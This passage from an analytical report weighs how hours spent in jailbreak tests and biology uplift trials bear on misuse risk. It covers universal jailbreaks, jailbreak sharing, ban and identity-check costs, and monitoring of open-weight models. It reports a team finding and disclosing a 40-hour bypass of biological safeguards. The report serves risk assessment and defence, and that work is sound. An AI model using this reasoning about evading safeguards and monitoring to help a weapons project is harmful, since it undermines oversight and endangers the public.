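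Some of the same researchers then recruited students to break into real computers. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes this pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The students attacked an ordinary network of 22 Unix workstations while other people went on using it. They were final-year computer engineering students with normal user accounts, chosen because they also worked with computers in their spare time. The researchers wanted attackers of similar expertise because they had no good way to include skill in a single measure of effort. They also worried that nobody would get in, which would have left them with little to analyze.

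That worry proved unnecessary in the experiments that followed. Jonsson and Janczewski (1997), in *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments*, describe these as a student project. The students started with no special knowledge of security and had about four weeks. Their working time had no fixed limit, though the organizers expected 40 to 80 hours. The students tried to make as many intrusions as possible and reported how much effort each one took.

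In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson used data from experiments with student attackers and proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and when they do it is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they work through known methods and are much more likely to succeed. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and the chance of success is small again. Within the standard phase, the working times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the success rate were constant. Most of the students' effort went into this phase, according to *Practical Experimentation as a Tool for Vulnerability Analysis and Security Evaluation* (1995), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments.

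This is some of the best evidence for the constant rate assumed by the 3/T bound, but it covers only the middle phase of an attack. The students succeeded repeatedly using known methods against ordinary systems of the early 1990s. Testers facing a well-defended AI model may quickly run out of known methods and spend most of their time in the innovative phase, where the study provides no comparable evidence of a constant rate. The data also measure the time between successful break-ins, whereas a developer who has seen no universal jailbreak wants to know how long it would take to find the first one.

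The phases also suggest that short attempts could be misleading. A beginner who stops after 16 hours might still be learning, and so have had little chance to succeed. This is less of a concern for the classifier bounty because most participants had some jailbreaking experience, though they still had to learn how a new defense behaved.

Even a well-designed experiment can leave its unit of effort unclear. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) needed a typical time for a successful attack on an industrial control system. They read the Chalmers results as about four hours for a team of two, but could not tell whether that meant four hours in total or four hours for each person. They chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", which doubled one of the main inputs to their model.

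### Does an attacker pay once or for every question?

How to interpret the time to a first jailbreak also depends on how many times an attacker would have to spend that long. A long weapons project would require many answers, and Sharma and colleagues add that non-experts would need those answers to be reliable because they usually cannot check the science themselves.

If a project requires answers to 100 prohibited questions, a universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find works out at 24 minutes per question. Finding a separate jailbreak for each question, at two hours each, would take 200 hours. The universal jailbreak therefore takes less time overall, even though it takes 20 times as long to find as a jailbreak for one question. Interpreting a report that someone got one answer in two hours, or found a universal method in 40, requires knowing how many answers an attacker would want.

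*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes that developers capture this difference by plotting, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak would produce a line that stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, while one who needs a separate jailbreak for each request would produce a slower, steadier climb. Two red-teamers could take equally long to reach their first success and have very different lines afterward.

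A reusable method can also spread, and people who get a copy skip nearly all the work of developing it. McQueen and colleagues built this into their model of computer break-ins. If an attacker already has a working tool for a known weakness, the model assigns the same eight hours to a novice and an expert. If the attacker can't use any known weakness and has to wait for or discover a new one, the formula gives about 21 days for an expert and 193 days for a novice. These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, but a similar contrast is plausible for AI, so the time an expert needs to invent a jailbreak is a poor guide to the time a beginner needs to use it.

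Developers can respond by making jailbreaks short-lived. In the safety case, the imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people report for a reward, or that appear on the internet. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. An attacker whose project lasts for months might then have to pay for a new jailbreak several times. A jailbreak could last much longer if one careful person keeps it private, because sharing it widely gives the developer more chances to notice it.

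Bans make the search itself take more time and effort. Constant bans would interrupt a test and make its results erratic, so the safety case recommends leaving testers' accounts open. Instead, the developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

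Account bans can add more time than the search itself takes. For example, a ten-hour search at 100 messages per hour, which is close to the pace in some of the bounties, involves 1,000 messages. If the system bans the account after every 100 messages and a replacement takes two hours to set up, ten bans add 20 hours and triple the total time. If a replacement requires a new identity document that the attacker cannot get, the attacker cannot continue the search.

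The extra time deters someone only if it makes the project longer than they are willing to spend on it. A novice who expects a project to take six weeks and would give up after eight would be deterred by another three weeks, but not by another day.

In February 2026, commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about Anthropic's revised safety policy, argued about how much the time needed to jailbreak a model matters. One commenter thought about ten hours of effort was enough to jailbreak basically any model. They argued that anyone serious about building a biological weapon would spend vastly longer on the rest of the project, so needing a jailbreak would be only a minor inconvenience. The commenter said they had thought about the question for only about five hours and might be wrong.

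One person replied that the jailbreak offered as evidence concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards were not meant to cover. A member of the team behind that jailbreak confirmed this. The team had later found a way past the biological safeguards too, which took closer to 40 person-hours and worked in a range of settings. They reported it, and the developer patched it. Another person noted that finding a jailbreak requires sending many queries, which makes the person doing it much easier to catch through monitoring, even if the work takes only ten hours. A third asked whether someone without expertise could tell a correct answer from the wrong ones that a partly successful jailbreak might produce.

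The original commenter has a good case on time alone if the attacker has to spend the time only once. A person working full time for a year puts in about 2,000 hours. Ten hours is 0.5% of that and 40 hours is 2%, and neither seems likely to stop someone who has already committed to the year. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's findings, Davies (2025) gives a similar order of magnitude for experts, with about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

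But the commenter was mainly discussing jailbreaks for single questions, and accepted that universal ones were much harder to develop. At ten hours per question, 100 questions would take 1,000 hours, or half of the year. The total would probably be lower, because an attacker would get faster with practice and some methods would work on several related questions, but it would still be a substantial part of the project.

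The reply about monitoring is also strong, because the risk of being caught is a different kind of deterrent from the loss of time. If each message in a 1,000-message search has a 0.1% chance of leading an investigator to the sender, the attacker has a 63% chance of being caught before finishing. That risk could deter someone who would happily give up another ten hours. The deterrent depends on the developer investigating what its monitors flag, and a person who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else avoids most of the exposure.

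Monitoring also works only when the model runs on the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it where the developer can't see the failed attempts or ban an account. Davies reports that such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

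## How long have participants in biology uplift trials worked, and what did they achieve?

Biology uplift trials measure how far people get with work that an AI model is supposed to help them do. Participants have had from an hour and a half for a single question to about 150 hours in a laboratory. Novices with AI models have answered far more written questions correctly than novices with only the internet. Results for attack plans are mixed, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant gain in its main outcome.

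### Planning trials in 2024 and 2025

In the early trials, people planned a biological attack on paper and experts graded the plans. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave each team seven weeks and each member up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the 15 teams, the difference in viability between plans made with and without a model had a p-value of 0.64. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

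OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) included 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants had at most five hours for all the tasks and spent about half an hour on each. Access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Meta ran a similar trial for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some practical experience in science or operations. Access to the model made no significant difference.

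In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed these ratios a lot.

RAND found no uplift, although it gave its participants several times as many hours as Anthropic did. If time were the main factor, one would expect RAND to have found more uplift than Anthropic. However, the models improved a great deal between the two trials, and the tasks and grading also differed.

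### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) wanted to study people working for longer, on more kinds of task and with several models at once. "In silico" means done entirely on computers. Most of the researchers were at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

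The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without models.

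Participants had up to 1.5 hours per question on four of the written tests, and up to 4 or 6 hours on the other two. The coding tasks had a limit of 5 hours. The longest exercise, a virology design problem in six parts, had a limit of 13 hours, including 2 hours for reading.

The study would have taken about 1,240 person-hours if everybody had used all the time available. The ten people who answered the written questions would have accounted for about 820 of those hours, or 82 each. The true total was presumably lower, because participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since their last recorded answer.

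Participants with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times "more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

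The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices apparently failed to get the models' best answers, or got them and chose something else. A study of novices with little training in using models may therefore measure their skill at using models as much as what the models know.

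### What happened as they kept working

Every 30 minutes, the researchers asked participants for their best guess and their confidence in it, so the study shows what participants gained from additional time as well as their final results.

Scores rose over time on most of the tests for participants with models, but stayed largely flat for those with only the internet. An extra hour evidently helped people more when they could use it to question a model, compare answers from several models and correct mistakes. People who had not found an answer by searching the web in the first half hour usually did not find it in the second half hour.

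Participants could stop early, which makes these curves harder to interpret. If people who were doing well kept going while others gave up, the average score among those still working would rise even if nobody improved. But participants without models could also stop early, and their scores hardly changed.

The 13-hour virology problem was the exception. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that could be chance, and the scores of those with models fell slightly over time. This doesn't show that models stop helping on long tasks, because the researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, so much of the exercise was interpreting a document that a model might otherwise have helped them find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which affected three of the ten grading criteria for one of the six parts.

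### Did the novices really beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%.

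On these three tests, the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long. An expert with another hour might look up a half-remembered detail or notice an error, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model is better than an expert given equal time.

Time alone does not explain the novices' scores, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored only 10% on the pathogen test and 5% on the virology test. The experts also had an advantage on some of the tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same pathogen and molecular biology tests, notes that the experts answered sets of questions matched to their own fields.

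Because novices recorded answers every half hour, researchers could make the comparison fairer by grading each novice's answers at 30 minutes and comparing those scores with the experts'. On the pathogen test, where scores with models rose over time, the novices' lead would probably shrink. The mismatch in time limits does not affect the 4.16 figure, because novices with and without models had the same limits.

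In their written comments, 89.6% of the study's participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. That seems too strong as a conclusion about weapons, because the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and a model that answers a troubleshooting question might still refuse a request that is openly about causing harm.

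### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, one of OpenAI's models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that it was unclear whether this would let novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not (METR, 2026). Earlier laboratory trials had been short, small (ten participants or fewer), or both.

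*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the research organization Active Site. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards.

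Participants worked on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants goals and safety training but no protocols, and staff offered no technical help. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning and virus production.

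The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 on average, or 148 hours each and about 22,600 person-hours in all. They were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions and could use the study's computers only during sessions, so the total is much easier to interpret than most figures of this kind. It still measures attendance rather than time on task, since someone waiting for an experiment to finish would have counted as present.

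Participants also could not spend all 148 hours on any one task. The researchers released the tasks at different times, and the last became available only in session 23, which left 17 sessions (68 hours) for that task and all the others. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could start virus production, so those who took longer on cell culture had less time for it.

### Few people finished

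Only four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). No individual task showed a significant difference either, though success was more common with models on four of the five. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059).

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. This might better estimate how much models help people who persist. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and people who stay in a study may differ from those who leave in ways that random assignment does not balance.

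There were nine completions in total, so the main result is consistent with models either greatly reducing or greatly increasing the completion rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and chose the number of participants to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large (its statistical power). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested.

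The researchers estimate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss an effect of that size nearly two times out of three. Doubling the odds would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would miss a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices given these tasks and this much time.

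The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, more people got there with models than without. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, instead reports an advantage on 16 of 17 measures. Both counts are weaker evidence than they may look, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead can be counted several times. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

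### How much sooner did people succeed?

Hong and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves to plot the share of each group that had succeeded by each day of the trial. Each curve starts at zero and steps up whenever someone succeeds. People who drop out are counted until they leave. The curve ends below 100% if some people have still not succeeded when the trial ends.

The researchers compared the two curves using a single number for each group, the restricted mean survival time. This is the average time participants went without succeeding, up to the end of the trial. Anyone who never succeeded counts as having taken the whole trial. For example, if one person succeeds on day 20 of a 50-day trial and another never does, their average is (20 + 50)/2, or 35 days. The measure equals the area under the curve showing the share of people who have not yet succeeded.

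For cell culture, the average time was 33.3 days with models and 39.3 days without. The difference of about six days is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11 days. Participants attended five four-hour sessions a week, so six calendar days correspond to roughly 17 hours in the laboratory.

The six-day difference arises because more people succeeded with models and those who succeeded were also quicker. The averages and success rates suggest, if dropouts are ignored, that successful participants finished on about day 24 with models and day 28 without. The benefit looks larger when the same two curves are summarized by the day on which half of each group had succeeded, which was day 31 with models and day 45 without.

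Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so time to completion doesn't measure how long any one task took. Hong and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign of how efficiently people managed the whole workflow. Participants with access to models also needed fewer attempts at cell culture, typically three instead of four, which supports the idea that they wasted less effort.

The researchers found no significant difference in timing for the other tasks after the opening exercise or for the core sequence as a whole. So few people succeeded that the curves stay close to zero. By the same rough calculation, the nine completions of the core sequence came about two and a half weeks before the end on average, so they were not all last-minute.

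Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish. A longer trial would be more informative if more participants finished. For example, if extra weeks raised the internet-only completion rate to 20%, a trial with the same number of people would have about a 60% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, by a standard approximation, compared with about 36% in the actual trial. The researchers would still want more participants.

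Extending the trial would also make it harder to say which models it had tested. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the available models already differed between earlier and later sessions.

### Did people who used the models more do better?

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over the eight weeks. On average, participants sent 23 messages a day, and two in five never uploaded an image.

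Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. They suggest that getting useful help may require more skill than participants gained from the four hours of training before the trial.

The trial's data are too weak to show whether heavier use helped participants succeed. A participant whose use was one standard deviation above average had an estimated 1.39 times the odds of success, which would raise a 69% chance to about 75%. But the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which corresponds to a chance of about 61% to 86%.

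In AISI's laboratory studies, by contrast, heavier use was associated with success, possibly because determined people ask more questions. Some participants may instead ask more questions because their experiments keep failing, which would bias the results the other way and make heavy use look useless. Token counts cannot distinguish determined participants from those who are struggling.

The models gave participants workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on the molecular cloning task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An extra hour with a model may help very little if it keeps giving a wrong answer and the user cannot recognize the error.

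Participants seem to have noticed these limits. Between the second and eighth week, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access increasingly believed models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Trials of newer models

In a study that Amazon published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues returned to attack planning with far more participants than the early trials had. The study tested a model that Amazon had not yet released and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology part had 139 participants, who had all taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field.

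Forty-nine participants worked on their plans for six hours with the model, and 45 worked for six hours with only the internet. Another 45 worked for six hours with only the internet, then returned for four hours to improve their plans with the model. The biology work totaled about 1,000 person-hours. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved both plans written from scratch and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. Biology did not meet this standard on any measure. Only radiological weapons did. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the company added safeguards and repeated the test.

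Nobody in the revision sessions came back for four hours without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the model, the additional time or a fresh look at the plan. This makes a positive result hard to interpret, but it strengthens the negative result in biology, where the model and the extra hours together did not produce a material gain.

The technical experts gave plans written with the model in six hours an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. They gave the same average to plans from people who had worked for ten hours and used the model only for the last four. The operational experts, who judged matters such as avoiding the police, gave the six-hour plans 21% and the ten-hour plans 29%. These are opinions about plans that nobody carried out, and the difference between the two groups of experts shows how uncertain the estimates are.

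Gupta and colleagues also tried to adjust the grading for the short sessions. They told the experts that participants had been under time pressure, whereas a real attacker might have weeks or months. A plan that covered the necessary steps in brief notes could still score high for completeness if the expert was fairly sure the participant could have filled in the details. This avoids penalizing participants for writing quickly, but it can't credit them for ideas they would have had with weeks to work.

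Reflection AI ran a smaller trial for Beam, an open-weight model that it described in November 2026. Twenty novices had five hours each. The company compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already download. The median score was zero with both models.

A median of zero means that at least half of the participants scored nothing. The result does not suggest that Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3, but a test on which most people score zero is bad at detecting differences. Two models could differ considerably in how much they help, and the typical novice could still score zero with either after five hours.

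Beam also illustrates that a model's own test scores are a poor guide to what novices will do with it. Working alone, it scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31% for experts. Reflection AI cautions that several of its question-and-answer tests do not measure how much a model improves a person's performance in the lab.

### Hours and results side by side

The table gives the maximum time participants could have worked, except for the laboratory trial, where it gives the hours they were present, estimated from attendance records. It omits a 16-hour Anthropic exercise on plant disease.

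| Trial | Hours per person | Total person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 15 teams, 2024 | Up to 80, over seven weeks | Not calculated | No significant difference in attack plans |
| OpenAI, 100 people, 2024 | Up to 5 | Up to 500 | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Llama 3, teams of two, 2024 | 6 | Not calculated | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 8 to 10 people per group, 2025 | Up to two days | Up to 60 person-days | Plans scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
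| Scale AI and SecureBio, written tests, 10 people, 2026 | Up to 1.5 to 6 per question, about 82 in all | Up to about 820 | Large uplift (4.16 times the odds across all the study's tests) |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, long tasks, 47 people, 2026 | Up to 5 or 13 per task | Up to about 420 | Uplift on coding tasks overall, none on the 13-hour virology problem |
| Laboratory trial, 153 people, 2026 | About 148 attended | About 22,600 | Core tasks completed by 5.2% with models and 6.6% without; cell culture about six days sooner with models |
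| Amazon, biology groups, 139 people, 2026 | 6 or 10 | About 1,000 | No material uplift |
| Beam and Kimi K3, 20 people, 2026 | 5 | About 100 | Median score of zero with both models |

The trials with the most hours did not find the most uplift, but their tasks also differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of extra time. The longest trial was the only one in which participants had to get laboratory experiments to work themselves. The largest gains came on questions with a definite answer, which a model can sometimes supply in a minute. Researchers can measure the effect of extra hours only by following the same people on the same task, as they did with the half-hourly answers and the laboratory curves. In the written tests, extra time mostly helped people who had models. In the laboratory, the group with models moved ahead on cell culture, but too few people finished the harder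 tasks to show whether it also moved ahead on those.

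## Do short sessions understate what a determined person could achieve?

Someone with an AI model can probably achieve much more in 1,000 hours than in ten, but people without a model would also achieve more in that time. Uplift depends on both, so a ten-hour study doesn't necessarily understate it.

More time cannot lower the share of people with a model who have finished a task, because anyone who has finished by hour 10 has also finished by hour 100. Test scores can fall, because people sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. They fell slightly for participants with models on Zhang and colleagues' 13-hour virology problem. But uplift can rise, fall or change sign with more time. Suppose a person needs 30 hours to learn to use a model well, and the model then halves the time a task takes. A task that takes 40 hours without the model takes 50 with it, so a short study would find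 that the model slows people down. A 400-hour task takes 230 hours with the model, so a long study would find a large benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose nobody can finish a task in the first 20 hours. After that, each person still working has a constant chance of finishing per hour, and takes another 200 hours on average with a model or 400 without one. By any later hour t, the share who have finished is 1 − e^(−(t−20)/200) with the model and 1 − e^(−(t−20)/400) without it.

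| Time limit (hours) | Finished with model | Finished without | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| 156 | 49% | 29% | About 20 | 2.4 |
| 297 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 8 | 12.6 |

The model halves the average working time after hour 20, and this effect stays constant, but the uplift researchers measure depends on when they stop the study. They find none if they stop at 16 hours. At 156 hours, the length of the laboratory trial's 39 sessions, the share of people who have finished is about 20 percentage points higher with the model than without it. This gap peaks at about 297 hours, when half the people without the model have finished, and then shrinks as more of them finish.

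Whether uplift appears to grow with time also depends on the statistic used. The gap in percentage points rises and then falls, the odds ratio keeps rising, and the ratio of the two success rates falls from 1.7 at 156 hours to 1.09 at 1,000. Published trials use different statistics. Zhang and colleagues' main result is an odds ratio, while Hong and colleagues report a ratio of success rates.

In this example, a very determined person gets less uplift than a moderately determined one, if uplift means the increase in their chance of success. Someone willing to work for 1,000 hours would probably succeed without the model. Someone who would give up after 156 hours has a 49% chance with the model instead of 29%. The very determined person is still more dangerous, and with the model they succeed about 200 hours sooner on average.

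### Time saved and the cut-off effect

Time saved is a better measure than success at a fixed deadline because it doesn't depend on when the researchers chose to stop. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, argues for measuring how long people take with and without AI. It proposes timing people on about 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model. It also suggests measuring how much value each additional hour of human work adds, which would show directly whether people are still making progress. People are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, which makes new comparison data hard to collect. Hour-long tasks would also reveal little about projects that take months.

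Measuring time saved in a long project is difficult because of the cut-off effect. In the worked example, people take 220 hours on average with the model and 420 without, a saving of 200 hours. But if researchers stop at 156 hours and average the times of those who finished, they leave out everyone who would have taken longer. They get averages of about 80 hours with the model and 84 without, and might conclude that the model saves four hours.

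Hong and colleagues used the restricted mean survival time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Here it gives a saving of about 17 hours, far below 200. In the laboratory trial, many people in both groups had not succeeded at cell culture when time ran out, so the full saving could be considerably larger than the six days that Hong and colleagues measured.

Researchers can estimate the average time more accurately if they record when each person finished or stopped. If the success rate is constant, the average time is the total hours worked by everyone, including those who failed, divided by the number of completions. With 100 people in each group and a 156-hour limit, people with the model would work about 9,870 hours after hour 20 and produce 49 completions, or about one per 200 hours. The other group would work about 11,530 hours over the same period and produce 29, or about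 one per 400 hours. This method gives the right answer here, but it assumes that the success rate stays the same after the study ends. No calculation can recover the average times from the 16-hour study, because nobody finished.

Average time saved also stops making sense if some people would never finish without a model, which may be a problem for hard tasks. In a crop disease exercise that Anthropic describes in its card for Fable 5.1, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. In such cases, the most useful figure to publish would be the share of people who had finished at each point in time, with and without the model.

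### Why short sessions might understate uplift

People need time to learn how to use a model. In a six-hour study, a participant who spends three hours finding out what the model is good at has only half the session left to benefit from it. An attacker would need to spend that time only once.

Laboratory work also involves unavoidable waiting. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to keep cells growing through three successive rounds, and those who sent DNA for sequencing waited up to a day for the results. A short session may end before people can find out whether the model's advice worked and, if it didn't, ask what went wrong.

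Recovering from errors also takes time. Red-teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it gave overoptimistic plans but revised them readily when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, but someone with several weeks might discover the same errors through failed experiments. However, Anthropic reports that reviewers found the earlier Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes, so extra time would not always have helped.

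Hong and colleagues give another reason to expect more from longer trials. Participants with models more often reached later laboratory steps, and people who get that far may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but it assumes that models don't give bad advice on the remaining steps.

### Why short sessions might overstate uplift

A model can summarize the literature or suggest an approach in minutes, so much of its help may come in the first few hours. If the rest of a project depends on manual skill or scarce materials, a study that covers only those first hours will overstate the model's usefulness. Even the eight-week laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

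Short studies also tend to end with a plan that nobody carries out. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 describes an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against an engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. If the average is right, Mythos 5 made the teams about 36 times as fast, counting 16 hours as two working days.

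That is a very large time saving, but nobody did the task without AI, and *We need to get serious about uplift studies* warns that people are bad at estimating how long work takes. Anthropic also could not test in the laboratory whether the biological designs from its evaluations would work. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Comparing how quickly people wrote plans leaves out the time needed to fix them, if they can be fixed.

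The group without a model might also catch up because its members learn more by working unaided, not only because they have more time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which developers learned a new Python library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. If something similar happens in biology, people without a model might start slowly but handle the later stages better. One trial of programmers is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to assume that an early lead lasts.

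Some of a model's weaknesses are also hard to see in a short session. Red-teamers reported that Mythos 5 lost track of constraints in long sessions and missed how errors compound in projects with many steps. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompting could help the model keep track of constraints.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It lists longer runs by the model, more prompting and further training among the ways to draw out more capability. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the most anyone could get from the model.

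One of Anthropic's automated tests gives some support to the idea that short sessions understate what a determined person could achieve. Models used tools for up to two hours to design RNA sequences that would score highly on an unknown measure. In a second version, they had 24 hours, twice as much text to work with, and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 did better in the second version on every measure except its overall accuracy at predicting scores. The test cannot separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the reports, but a real user could have both.

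By contrast, Anthropic says in the card for Fable 5 that it gives less weight to "results based on short-term use" because AI tends to do less well in real settings than on well-specified tests, a view it bases mostly on experience with software engineering. It adds that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with models and often repeated attempts, and that capabilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered the model poorly.

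These positions are compatible because OpenAI is describing what the best possible effort might achieve, while Anthropic is describing what people are likely to achieve in practice. Three months later, in its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that its automated, time-limited tests may also err in the other direction, by missing the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

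These views are harder to defend as a basis for the two companies' classification decisions. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need its strictest biological classification because the model scored below the relevant threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. If those scores are lower bounds, the model's true capability could still be above the threshold. Anthropic gave less weight to short-term results, which also favored the less restrictive classification, because the 16-hour exercise was among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace scarce experts. However, Anthropic called the judgment unclear and restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities anyway.

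### Do people get better at using models?

If people improve a lot with practice, short studies would seriously understate how much help an experienced user could get. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) notes that most studies of people using AI cover hours or weeks, while real use develops over months or years. The longer studies that exist give mixed results.

Anthropic's *Economic Index report* on learning curves (2026) compared newer Claude users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

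This could mean that people learn through practice. But Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been better at using AI from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left before it collected its data. It compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they gained experience.

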